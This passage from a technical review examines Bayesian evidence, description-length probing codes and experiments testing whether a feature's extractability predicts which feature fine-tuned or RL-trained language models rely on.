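or 6.2 bits. Four labels of each kind in a fixed order have a probability of only 1/630, or 9.3 bits, which is worse than the uniform code. The 256 possible sequences share a total probability of 1, so a model that makes some of them more likely than 1/256 must make others less likely.

The table compares this coin with a simpler and a more flexible model. The entries are in bits.

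| Model | Eight "present" | Seven "present", one "absent" | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, with nothing to learn | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One coin with an unknown bias | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| A separate coin of unknown bias for each label | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The fair coin is too simple to represent the pattern in the first two columns. The eight separate coins can fit any labels perfectly, since each can have a bias of 0 or 1. But averaged over the prior, each coin gives its label a probability of one half, so the evidence is always 1/256. A probe that memorises its training labels has the same problem, which is why Bayesian evidence appeals to people who worry that probes are too powerful.

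Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe the penalty for flexibility with a formula. The evidence is roughly the likelihood of the best-fitting weights multiplied by the *Occam factor*, which is the width of the posterior (the distribution over the weights once the labels are known) divided by the width of the prior. For eight "present" labels, the best-fitting coin has a likelihood of 1 and the posterior is about a ninth as wide as the prior, so the evidence is again about 1/9.

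### One label at a time

By the product rule of probability, the evidence is also a product of predictions, each based on all the earlier labels:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(y_i\mid y_{<i},\,x_{1:i}\big).$$

To make each prediction, an exact Bayesian learner averages over all the probes in the family, weighted by the current posterior. After $i$ identical labels, the coin model predicts the same label again with probability $(i+1)/(i+2)$, so eight of them have the probability

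$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac45\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac67\cdot\frac78\cdot\frac89 = \frac19 .$$

The first label takes 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the eighth 0.17. If the sender and receiver of an online code made exact Bayesian predictions and updated them after every label, the length of their message would therefore equal the negative log evidence. The order of the labels would not affect the length. The product is 1/72 whether the exception comes first or last.

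If the loss-data curve plots the loss of the Bayesian average over probes against the number of examples, its height at $n$ is the expected number of bits that the next label adds to the negative log evidence. The area under the curve up to $n$ is the negative log evidence itself. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label had the highest probability at one point on the curve.

Bayesian evidence thus depends on dataset size in the same way as the online code does. If Bayesian probes had the losses in the running example, feature A (the surface cue) would have higher evidence with 1,024 labels, but feature B (the structural property) would have higher evidence with 4,096.

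### How the practical codes differ

The gap between the variational code and the ideal Bayesian code, stated earlier without proof, follows from Bayes' rule, which holds for every setting of the weights:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\alpha(\theta)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p(\theta\mid y,x)} .$$

Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the sender's distribution $\beta$ gives

$$-\log_2 p(y\mid x) = L_{\text{var}}(\beta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\beta\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y,x)\big).$$

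The divergence is never negative, so the variational code is never shorter than the negative log evidence under the same prior. The two are equal only if $\beta$ is the exact posterior.

In practice, the online code has no such guarantee. The table shows several methods applied to the coin, with the exception last.

| Method | Eight "present", bits | Seven "present", then "absent", bits |
|---|---|---|
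| Bayesian evidence, or exact online code | 3.17 | 6.17 |
| Variational code, $\beta$ equal to the posterior | 3.17 | 6.17 |
| Variational code, $\beta$ equal to the posterior after four "present" labels | 3.48 | 6.48 |
| Online code with updates only after labels 1, 2 and 4 | 3.47 | 5.79 |
| Online code with one coin drawn from the posterior for each label (average length) | 3.92 | 7.66 |
| Online code with the best-fitting coin for each label | 1.00 | unlimited |

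An ordinary trained probe is closest to the last row, because it uses a single setting of the weights. After one "present" label, the best-fitting coin always lands on "present". Using that coin saves more than 2 bits if the pattern continues, but gives the exception an infinitely long code. Updating in blocks, rather than after every label, lengthens the code for eight identical labels but shortens it for the other sequence, because the model gives the exception a higher probability. A practical online code can therefore be longer or shorter than the negative log evidence.

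A probe's training settings can also act as an unstated prior. Early stopping in gradient descent has the effect of a quadratic penalty on the weights, a known result that *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces numerically. Such a penalty corresponds to a normal prior.

Immer and colleagues describe the minimum description length principle behind Voita and Titov's probes as equivalent to Bayesian evidence for a probabilistic model. The equivalence holds for an exact Bayesian code, but Voita and Titov's two codes only approximate one. The variational code also has an explicit sparsity prior, while the online code has whatever prior its training procedure implies. This difference may be another reason the two codes disagreed on coreference.

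### The Laplace approximation

Real probes have too many weights for an exact integral. Drawing random weights from the prior and averaging their likelihoods doesn't work either, because almost no random probe fits the labels. The *Laplace approximation* uses the shape of the posterior around its peak:

1. Train the probe to find the weights $\theta^*$ with the highest posterior probability.
2. Calculate how sharply the log posterior curves downwards at $\theta^*$ in every direction.
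3. Replace the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature, whose volume has a simple formula.

For a probe with $D$ weights, and with $\Sigma$ for the inverse of the curvature matrix, the result is

$$\ln p(y\mid x) \approx \ln p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x) + \ln\alpha(\theta^*) + \frac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi + \frac12\ln\det\Sigma .$$

The first term measures the fit, and the other three make up the Occam factor.

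For the sequence with one exception, the formula gives 6.12 bits, very close to the correct 6.17. For eight identical labels it gives 0.17 bits instead of 3.17, because the posterior peaks at the edge of the possible range ($q=1$), where a normal distribution fits badly. A probe's weights determine its probabilities through the log-odds of "present". Rewriting the same coin in terms of these log-odds gives 3.29 bits for the eight identical labels, which is much closer to the correct value, and 6.23 bits for the sequence with one exception, which is about as accurate as before. As Lotfi and colleagues warn, the Laplace approximation, unlike the true evidence, depends on how one writes the parameters.

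They also point out that the approximation includes only one peak, while a neural network's posterior has many. They illustrate this with a model whose single parameter affects the data only through its sine. Widening the prior adds good and bad parameter values in the same proportion, so the true evidence stays roughly constant, while the Laplace estimate falls. This problem mostly affects probes with hidden layers, since the posterior of a linear probe with a normal prior has a single peak.

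Even a linear probe can have a curvature matrix so large that researchers have to approximate it. A linear probe from BERT-base to 45 part-of-speech tags, for example, has about 34,600 parameters, so its matrix would have more than a billion entries.

The Bayesian information criterion, the approximation that Ray Choudhury and Kalra applied to simple probes, keeps only the terms that grow with the number of examples. It does not account for the prior or how far the posterior has narrowed, which helps explain why it gave a far longer code than Voita and Titov measured.

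### Choosing the probe by its evidence

Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation to choose a probe for each representation. They train three probes, one linear and the others with one and two hidden layers of 100 units. Each layer has its own weight decay, a penalty on squared weights equivalent to a normal prior. Stronger decay corresponds to a narrower prior. During training, they repeatedly adjust the decay to raise the estimated evidence. The representation's score is the highest evidence among the three probes. They interpret this score as the inductive bias the representation provides for the task. The procedure needs no held-out data.

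Strictly speaking, a prior tuned on the labels is no longer a prior. This hardly matters with three architectures and a few decay values, since a sender could specify the architecture in 1.6 bits. It could matter a lot with many adjustable settings. In the extreme case that Lotfi and colleagues describe, the search includes a prior concentrated on a single overfitted solution. That prior has very high evidence, even though the solution generalizes badly.

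Immer and colleagues tested the method on 28 tasks. The word-level tasks were to predict part of speech, tense, number and case. Another set was to label the grammatical relation between two words. These tasks covered six languages, and the representations were multilingual BERT, fastText, a random vector for each word in the vocabulary, and pure noise. Four more tasks, including MNLI, used whole English sentences or passages.

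In Immer and colleagues' study, random representations never had higher evidence than pre-trained ones. This was an easy test to pass, because the random representations were fresh noise for every example and carried no information. The untrained networks that did so well in Zhang and Bowman's experiments still preserved the identity of nearby words. Immer and colleagues' baseline with a fixed random vector per word is a fairer comparison with these networks, and it did better than noise.

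The probe with the highest evidence was seldom linear on word-level and relation tasks, except with noise, where a linear probe that always predicts the most common label is enough. On two of the sentence tasks, BoolQ and RTE, a linear probe had the highest evidence for every representation. That evidence was not much higher than for noise, so these probes may also have predicted little more than the most common label. Immer and colleagues suspect that averaging the vectors of all the words in a passage loses too much information.

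fastText had higher evidence than BERT on tense, and on every word-level task in Turkish. Turkish words are built from long chains of suffixes, and fastText computes its vectors from parts of words, which may explain the result. BERT was better on case in the other languages that have it, and on grammatical relations in all of them. Comparing each representation with its own best probe makes fastText's lead on some tasks more credible, since one can't put it down to a probe that happened to suit fastText.

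Even linear probes could overfit. When Immer and colleagues weakened the weight decay of a linear probe for German parts of speech on BERT, the gap between its training and test losses grew and the evidence fell. In another experiment, on English parts of speech, they gave every weight of a linear probe its own decay. Tuning these decays pushed a sizeable group of weights almost to zero for each representation. Like the experiments with wide random networks, these results suggest that a linear probe isn't automatically weak.

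### Evidence from training losses

The sequential form of the evidence suggests a cheaper estimate, which is to add up the losses from training. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, worked out when this is valid. If $\theta$ is a single sample from the posterior after the first $i-1$ labels, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid y_{<i})}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i)\big] \;\ge\; -\log_2 p(y_{1:n}),$$

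where the conditioning on inputs is left out for brevity. The gap is the sum of the divergences between each posterior and the next. The row for one randomly drawn coin in the earlier table is an example, with 3.92 bits against 3.17. Averaging the predictions of several samples before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

In some models, gradient descent can produce the posterior samples. For linear regression with a normal prior, one draws the starting weights from the prior, adds noise to the targets, and trains to convergence on the examples so far, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. The trained weights are an exact sample from the posterior. One then adds the loss on the next example to the sum and repeats the process with that example included. Lyle and colleagues extend the result to infinitely wide neural networks with a modified training procedure.

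Both results are for regression with squared error. They don't strictly cover even a linear probe that predicts whether a feature is present, because such a probe normally trains on the logarithmic loss. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) discusses two further obstacles in ordinary fine-tuning. A single run gives one set of weights rather than a posterior, and after the first pass through the data, the losses no longer measure predictions on new examples.

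The experimental support for ordinary networks is also weaker. Lyle and colleagues found that a lower sum of training losses was associated with a lower test loss in a small set of image networks trained on FashionMNIST, but they call this result preliminary. Lyle also found that on CIFAR-10, a gradient step changed the loss on other training images about as much as the loss on test images, even after several passes through the training data. If this is typical, the later passes may not distort the sum much. But this supports using the sum to predict test performance, not to estimate the Bayesian evidence accurately.

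### Does high evidence mean good generalization?

Lotfi and colleagues object that Bayesian evidence measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, while people choosing between trained models want to know how well the posterior will predict new data. A vague prior makes the first few labels very improbable, which can keep the evidence low long after the model has learned to predict well. This effect fades only as more data arrive.

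In one of their examples, they generated 100 noisy data points from a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order 9. They compared a model with waves up to order 9 with a model that stopped at order 3 and so could not represent the true function. The log evidence was 28.9 for the larger model and 53.8 for the smaller one, yet the larger model predicted new points better from about 50 data points onwards. The smaller model would have kept the higher evidence until there were 297 data points.

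The prior was much too wide for the high-frequency waves. When Lotfi and colleagues narrowed it to match the way they had generated the data, the order-9 model predicted well with both few and many points. They still see a problem with the evidence itself, because they think it answers a different question even when the prior is reasonable.

They also compared 25 image networks, using Laplace estimates of the evidence. With a narrow prior, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. With wide priors the correlation became negative, although the prior hardly affected the accuracies. Choosing the prior's width to maximize the evidence, as Immer and colleagues do for probes, made the overall correlation positive. But when a single width was used for the whole network, the correlation remained negative among plain convolutional networks.

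Lotfi and colleagues disagree with Lyle and colleagues partly over the meaning of "faster". Lyle and colleagues had written that models which train faster have higher evidence, but Lotfi and colleagues found a model that needed fewer examples to become accurate and still had lower evidence, because its first prediction was so poor. Lyle's thesis defines speed as the area under the curve, not the number of steps to a chosen loss. The claim is true under this definition, but it is then little more than a restatement of the product rule.

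Lotfi and colleagues propose a *conditional* marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions for the first labels. In the running example, counting only the labels after the first 512 gives about 61 bits for feature A and 26 for feature B, which reverses their order. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a post on the ICLR blog track, challenges some of the paper's assumptions and questions how well the conditional version works in deep learning.

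PAC-Bayes bounds offer a defence of the ordinary marginal likelihood. These bounds are guarantees about the loss on new data of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution over weights. They depend on the predictor's average training loss and on the distribution's divergence from the prior, which are also the two terms of the variational code. In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out that for a predictor drawn from the exact posterior, maximizing the marginal likelihood is the same as minimizing one such bound, though it may not be the tightest. Lotfi and colleagues accept the connection but deny that it justifies choosing models by their marginal likelihood, because a model with a smaller upper bound on its loss can still have a higher loss. Arbel and colleagues nevertheless consider the marginal likelihood a reasonable guide to performance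 on new data.

The objection may matter less for forecasting reliance than for choosing a model. Two features that both fit the training labels lead to equally good predictions on new data from the same source, so generalization in this sense can't be used to predict which one the network will rely on. The early part of the curve, which Lotfi and colleagues want to leave out, may even be the useful part if a network tends to keep the feature it learns first.

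### From evidence to reliance

Immer and colleagues compare two representations using models that predict the same labels, so the ratio of the models' evidence is a *Bayes factor*, the factor by which the labels should change the odds between the two models. Comparing two features in one representation involves one model and two sets of labels, so the ratio is not a Bayes factor.

Like compression, the ratio depends on how common each feature is. To correct for this, a researcher can divide the evidence for each feature by the coin's evidence for the same labels. Each quotient is a genuine Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the number of bits the representation saves.

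As with the other measures, some of the inputs have to be ones on which the two features differ, because otherwise their labels form a single list and both features get the same score. With such inputs, the ratio has a meaning after all. Let $y_0$ be the labels on the inputs where features A and B agree, and let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the labels that A and B would give on the inputs where they disagree. The product rule gives

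$$\frac{p(y_0,a_1)}{p(y_0,b_1)} = \frac{p(a_1\mid y_0)}{p(b_1\mid y_0)} .$$

The left side is the ratio of the two features' evidence on the same inputs. The right side is the odds that a learner assigns to the remaining labels following A and not B, after training only on inputs where the features agree. For an exact Bayesian learner, relative extractability, measured as a ratio of evidence, therefore predicts reliance. None of the other measures has such a direct theoretical link to reliance.

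The same calculation applies to counterexamples. Suppose rule A has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$ and rule B has one of $2^{-60}$, and each rule allows 1% of labels to be wrong. Training examples that fit both rules leave A ahead by 40 bits, however many there are. Each counterexample that fits B but not A is 99 times as likely under B, which favors B by 6.6 bits, so seven of them put B ahead. Which rule is ahead therefore depends on the number of counterexamples, not on their share of the training set.

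A fine-tuned network is not an exact Bayesian learner, and even if it were, its prior would differ from that of a probe on frozen vectors. The probe's prior covers a few hundred or thousand new weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from one pre-trained setting of all the weights and changes them together. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the theoretical link holds despite these differences.

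The closest experiment is by Lyle and colleagues, who treated parts of a network's second-to-last layer as separate classifiers and added up each one's training losses. The parts with lower sums got larger weights in the final layer on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Lyle and colleagues also proved a related result for linear combinations of models, assuming the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for two features that usually occur together. The experiment measured losses and weights in the same training run, so it didn't predict the weights in advance, and a large weight doesn't show which feature the network would follow when two features conflict. Immer and colleagues compare representations, and Lotfi and colleagues compare evidence with test accuracy. None of the three papers measures the evidence for two competing features and then checks which of them a fine-tuned network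 relies on.

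## Tests on fine-tuned language models

Lovering and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether extractability predicts which feature a fine-tuned model relies on. For each pair of competing features, they measured the code length of each, fine-tuned a model on data in which the features mostly occurred together, and recorded how many counterexamples the model needed before it relied on the target feature.

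Their paper has two versions that use different statistics. The earlier version compares extractability with the required counterexample rate. The version revised after peer review uses an average test score instead and leaves out feature pairs that a model could not learn to detect. The numbers below come from the earlier version unless otherwise noted.

### Sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues started with artificial data, where they could control the features exactly. An LSTM read ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000 and gave a yes-or-no label. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of these sequences with counterexamples. They could easily generate target-only inputs from numbers, so they tested the LSTM on all four groups.

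| Target feature | Code length of target, kilobits | Code length of spurious feature, kilobits | Ratio of spurious to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Has the same number twice in a row | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| First and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

A high ratio means the target is easy to extract compared with the spurious feature. When the target was the number 1, the LSTM made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training set, or 200 sequences. When the target was having equal first and last numbers, the LSTM kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

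This test is coarse because it mainly compares one easy target with three hard ones. The code lengths for the three hard targets are within a factor of 2.3 of each other, while the code for the easy target is about 600 times shorter than the shortest of theirs. In the revised version, Lovering and colleagues say that more features with wider variation would make the result more solid. The first row also gives a rough idea of the measurement error. A 1 and a 2 should be equally easy for an LSTM to detect, so the ratio should be about 1, but it is 1.26.

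Two of the code lengths, 242 and 398 kilobits, exceed the 200 kilobits that the uniform code takes for 200,000 labels. Lovering and colleagues traced this to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks. Above 200 kilobits, the code length partly measures how overconfident those classifiers were, which may not match how hard the feature is to learn.

The four targets stayed in the same order when their code lengths were measured on different types of sequences. The target code lengths in the table come from classifiers that separated spurious-only sequences from sequences with both features. Classifiers that separated target-only sequences from sequences with neither feature gave 0.34, 194, 249 and 607 kilobits, with the longest code about 50% longer than in the table.

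### Twenty pairs of features in English

The main experiment used English sentences generated from templates, and the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature was always that the sentence obeys a particular rule, and there were three such rules:

- The verb agrees with its subject.
- Words such as "ever" appear only where English allows them, for example after "no" ("No girl ever played", but not "A girl ever played").
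- A verb that needs an object lacks one only if a word such as "what" takes its place ("I know what you recognized", but not "I know that you recognized").

Lovering and colleagues paired these rules with spurious features such as sentence length, tense, particular words, or whether a noun is singular. They had 20 pairs of features, counting easier and harder versions of some templates. The table shows BERT's code lengths, in bits, for five of these pairs. The last column is the spurious feature's code length minus the target's.

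| Target feature | Spurious feature | Target | Spurious | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with subject | Sentence begins with a particular word | 150 | 12 | 0.08 | −138 |
| Verb agrees with subject | Noun before the verb is singular | 93 | 77 | 0.83 | −16 |
| Verb agrees with subject | Verb agrees with the nearest noun | 113 | 305 | 2.70 | 192 |
| "Ever" is allowed | Sentence is in the present tense | 220 | 14 | 0.06 | −206 |
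| Object is missing only where allowed | Sentence is long | 443 | 28 | 0.06 | −415 |

The second row shows the pair from the earlier example sentences about teachers and lawyers. For BERT, the singular noun is only slightly easier to detect than agreement. The first three rows have the same target, but its code length varies from 93 to 150 bits because the probing sentences change with the spurious feature.

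Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and an LSTM that started from GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. They then introduced counterexamples at rates of 0%, 0.1% (about two sentences), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three random seeds for each.

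The tests left out target-only sentences because they are hard or impossible to write for two of the three rules. "Ever" needs a trigger like "no", so a model can always memorise the triggers, and a missing object needs a word like "what". Target-only sentences are possible for agreement, and Lovering and colleagues say in the revised version that using them would have strengthened the argument.

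The models needed more counterexamples when the target was harder to extract relative to the spurious feature. Across the 20 pairs, the Spearman correlation between the code-length ratio and the required counterexample rate was −0.82 for BERT. This correlation compares only ranks, and −1 means the two orders are exactly opposite. When the target was clearly easier to extract, the models solved the task without counterexamples, ignoring a spurious feature that fitted every training label.

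The classifiers' final accuracy could not have predicted this, because BERT and T5 exceeded 0.99 accuracy on every target feature when they learned it in isolation. A model that failed to use a target in the main experiment could therefore still learn it. Lovering and colleagues conclude that an easy feature can keep a model from using a harder one during fine-tuning, and that a feature is encoded well enough only if it is as available to the model as surface features of the text.

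### What the code lengths measured

Lovering and colleagues trained all the parameters of their classifiers, so these code lengths measure how quickly the whole model learns a feature, not what a probe can read from frozen representations.

Measuring a code length in this way is much like a series of short fine-tuning runs on a simpler task. The correlation therefore shows that when two features compete, the model tends to rely on the one it learns more quickly in isolation. That result is useful and wasn't guaranteed. People often cite the experiment as support for probing, but it doesn't test a frozen probe. Frozen and unfrozen measurements could easily rank features differently, as the earlier example of a linear probe for agreement suggests.

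The unfrozen version also saves less work than a frozen probe would. Its ten classifiers together train on about as many examples as one run on the full probing set, and it needs spurious-only inputs to separate the features. Anyone with such inputs could fine-tune the model on the real task and test it on them. The forecast is still useful for comparing many tasks built from the same few features, or for deciding how many counterexamples to collect.

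Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes reliance. The 20 pairs differ in their templates as well as in their code lengths, and something else about a template could make the target both slow to learn and unlikely to be used. They suggest testing for causation by first training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make the target easier to extract, and then checking whether fine-tuning needs fewer counterexamples.

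### Code length and area under the learning curve

In an appendix, Lovering and colleagues repeated the analysis with the area under the validation loss curve in place of code length. They do not say what the loss is plotted against, but it is normally training steps. The table gives the correlation between each measure's spurious-to-target ratio and the required counterexample rate. A more negative correlation means the measure is a better predictor.

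| Model | Code length | Approximate 95% interval | Area under the loss curve | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.59 to −0.93 | −0.64 | −0.28 to −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.44 to −0.89 | −0.72 | −0.41 to −0.88 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.32 to −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.57 to −0.92 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.07 to −0.77 | −0.56 | −0.16 to −0.80 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | 0.03 to −0.88 | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.61 |

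The intervals were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper. They use Fisher's transformation, which treats $\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)$ as roughly normal with standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $n$ is the number of pairs. For the four pre-trained models, $n$ is 20. The LSTM learned only 11 of the 20 pairs, so its $n$ is 11.

Code length predicts better for BERT and the area for T5, but the intervals overlap widely in both cases. The two measures are almost equal for RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both correlations average −0.68 over the four pre-trained models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either measure is better.

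These intervals probably understate the real uncertainty. The 20 pairs share three grammatical rules and a handful of spurious features, so they are not 20 independent observations. The required rate can take only seven values, which produces many ties, and each value rests on three random seeds, which is few given how widely McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs varied. On the other hand, overlap between the intervals is not a proper test of the difference between the two measures. Both measures describe the same pairs, so a proper test would also need the correlation between them.

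### One feature, a ratio or a difference

The hypothesis is about relative extractability, so the ratio should predict the required counterexample rate better than either feature's score alone. The next table shows how the required rate correlates with each feature's score and with the difference between the two scores. Each cell gives the result for code length, then for the area under the loss curve.

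| Model | Target alone | Spurious alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 / 0.47 | −0.71 / −0.62 | −0.84 / −0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 / 0.04 | −0.73 / −0.72 | −0.73 / −0.67 |
| T5 | 0.48 / 0.49 | −0.27 / −0.53 | −0.74 / −0.88 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 / 0.10 | −0.45 / −0.47 | −0.52 / −0.54 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 / 0.05 | −0.49 / 0.06 | −0.58 / −0.07 |

The signs are mostly as expected, since a target feature with a longer code should need more counterexamples and a spurious feature with a longer code should need fewer. Comparing the two features clearly improves the prediction for T5. It barely helps for RoBERTa, where the spurious feature's code length alone reaches −0.73 and the ratio reaches −0.74.

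Part of the reason may be that the experiment used only three kinds of target. For BERT, code lengths range from 93 to 443 bits for targets and from 12 to 3,421 bits for spurious features, so the target's code length had less chance to explain the outcome. A study with many targets and few spurious features might find the opposite.

The ratio and the difference give similar results here, but they make different predictions. In the table of BERT's code lengths, the last two pairs have the same ratio of 0.06, but the target's code is 206 bits longer than the spurious feature's in one pair and 415 bits longer in the other. Both pairs should need about the same number of counterexamples if the ratio matters, whereas the pair with the larger difference should need more if the difference matters.

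The Bayesian argument supports using the difference rather than the ratio, because a ratio of evidence corresponds to a difference in bits, and a gap twice as wide would take twice as many counterexamples to close. In the earlier version, when both measures are computed from code length, the difference predicts slightly better than the ratio for three of the four pre-trained models and worse by 0.01 for the fourth, RoBERTa. These margins are much too small to confirm the theory.

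### The revised results

The revised version replaces the required rate with the model's F-score averaged over all counterexample rates and test groups, which is simpler to interpret and has fewer ties. Lovering and colleagues also dropped any pair for which a model could not reach 90% accuracy on both features in isolation. This removed two of the 20 pairs for the pre-trained models, because the spurious features in those pairs were very hard to learn. They were presumably the two pairs that combined missing objects with singular or plural nouns, whose spurious features have code lengths of 3,421 and 3,200 bits for BERT.

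The correlations in the revised version have the opposite sign, since a higher F-score is better. Each cell again gives code length first and area under the loss curve second. (The caption for the area still names the required rate, but the signs fit the F-score.)

| Model | Target alone | Spurious alone | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 / −0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.67 |
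| RoBERTa | −0.26 / −0.12 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| T5 | −0.91 / −0.88 | 0.04 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.95 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 / −0.34 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.12 / −0.50 | 0.44 / −0.63 | 0.14 / −0.23 | 0.10 / −0.14 |

Averaged over the four pre-trained models, the two measures are again about tied with the ratio, at 0.73 for code length and 0.74 for the area. With the difference, code length is ahead by 0.82 to 0.73, but the results vary widely between models. Code length does far better for BERT (0.96 against 0.67), and the intervals just fail to overlap by the same rough calculation with 18 pairs. The area is ahead by almost as much for T5 (0.95 against 0.73). The better measure may depend on the model or on how it was trained. A new linear output layer replaced the text output T5 was pre-trained with, and T5 needed more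 counterexamples than the other pre-trained models. Lovering and colleagues suspect that the new layer was the reason, so they don't take T5's results as a sign that it encodes grammar less well.

T5 is also an exception to the main hypothesis. When code length is the measure, the target feature alone predicts T5's behaviour much better than the ratio does (−0.91 against 0.57). This result depends heavily on dropping the two pairs. When Lovering and colleagues kept them, the target alone reached only −0.57 and the ratio rose to 0.67. The spurious feature in those pairs was so hard to learn that no model was likely to rely on it. This makes the pairs easy to predict from the ratio but uninformative about the target.

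The researchers call such cases giveaways because even plain accuracy might have predicted them. Leaving these pairs out is sensible if the aim is to show that code length adds something to accuracy. The researchers report that accuracy had no predictive power with or without them. But two pairs out of 20 can move a correlation from −0.57 to −0.91, so the ranking of the columns in such a table is weak evidence.

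The revised version also repeats the analysis with the original outcome, the required counterexample rate. The correlation for the code-length ratio is −0.79 for BERT, −0.71 for RoBERTa and −0.55 for T5, all statistically significant. For GPT-2 it weakens from −0.50 to −0.29 and is no longer significant. So the result is solid for BERT and RoBERTa, and reasonably good for T5. For GPT-2 it depends on which outcome is used, since the average F-score gives a correlation of 0.73.

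### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned their models on correct labels. Chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text and receives a score for it, often from another model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability also predicts reliance under reinforcement learning.

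The researchers took a GPT-2 model already adapted to film reviews and trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model received the beginning of a review and had to continue it. A sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the target feature was present in the prompt and negative text if it was absent. The researchers added the features to the prompts as short prefixes. In one task, the target was a high rating out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

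They measured code lengths using Lovering and colleagues' method, but with five seeds instead of three. The last column gives the counterexample rate at which the model first earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio of code lengths | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
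| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, after the hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | 0 |
| Dollar sign, before the hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | 0 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |

The order is exactly what the hypothesis predicts. If these six rates were assigned to the tasks at random, they would match the prediction this well only once in 120 times. But the top and bottom rows were almost certain in advance, because Cruz and colleagues designed the count of spaces to be practically impossible for the model to extract. The order of the rating and film tasks is not certain either, because their ratios, 0.57 and 0.65, each have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. Tasks with a ratio above 1 still differ clearly from tasks with a ratio below 1.

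Even at the 0.5 rate in the top row, the model may not have used the target at all. At this rate, half of the training prompts are counterexamples and a quarter have neither feature, so a model that always writes negative text is right on three quarters of them. Cruz and colleagues saw a sharp drop in reward on prompts with both features in this task, and they suggest that the model had learned to always write negative text. Such a model would earn a high reward on spurious-only prompts without detecting either feature.

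Unlike Lovering and colleagues in their English experiments, Cruz and colleagues also tested target-only prompts, and the results were mixed. In the rating task, more counterexamples led to more reward on these prompts, as expected if the model is switching to the target feature. In the task where the target was the dash, the model used it even without counterexamples. In most of the other tasks, counterexamples improved the reward on spurious-only prompts but did not reliably improve it on target-only ones. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the three groups it saw in training as separate cases, and so had no rule for a fourth. The same may have happened in some of the English experiments.

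Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they took this as a sign that training had not converged. They argue that developers do the same when they keep only models that improved. This is a fair description of practice, but discarding the failed runs means that the results cover only successful ones. If training fails more often when the target is hard to extract, the discarded runs would have come mostly from the tasks with the lowest ratios.

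Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the reward depended on toxicity instead of sentiment, and across four tasks with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42, the reward on the two conflicting groups again rose with the ratio. In the other, the researchers trained a larger GPT-2 on the sentiment tasks, but because of limited hardware they used the smaller model's code lengths instead of its own.

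They also trained a small transformer on the four number-sequence targets from Lovering and colleagues' first experiment, with the digits 0 to 9 as the vocabulary. The model had to write an increasing sequence if the target was present and a decreasing one if it was absent. The code-length ratios ranked the targets in the same order as for the LSTM, but the ratio for the target in which the first and last numbers are equal was 0.29 instead of 0.001. Code-length ratios can evidently rank features within one experiment, but a value such as 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing across models and datasets.

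### Predicting performance with frozen probes

None of these experiments used frozen probes. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) did, in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, but they tested whether probe accuracies can predict a model's score on a task after fine-tuning, rather than its reliance on a feature.

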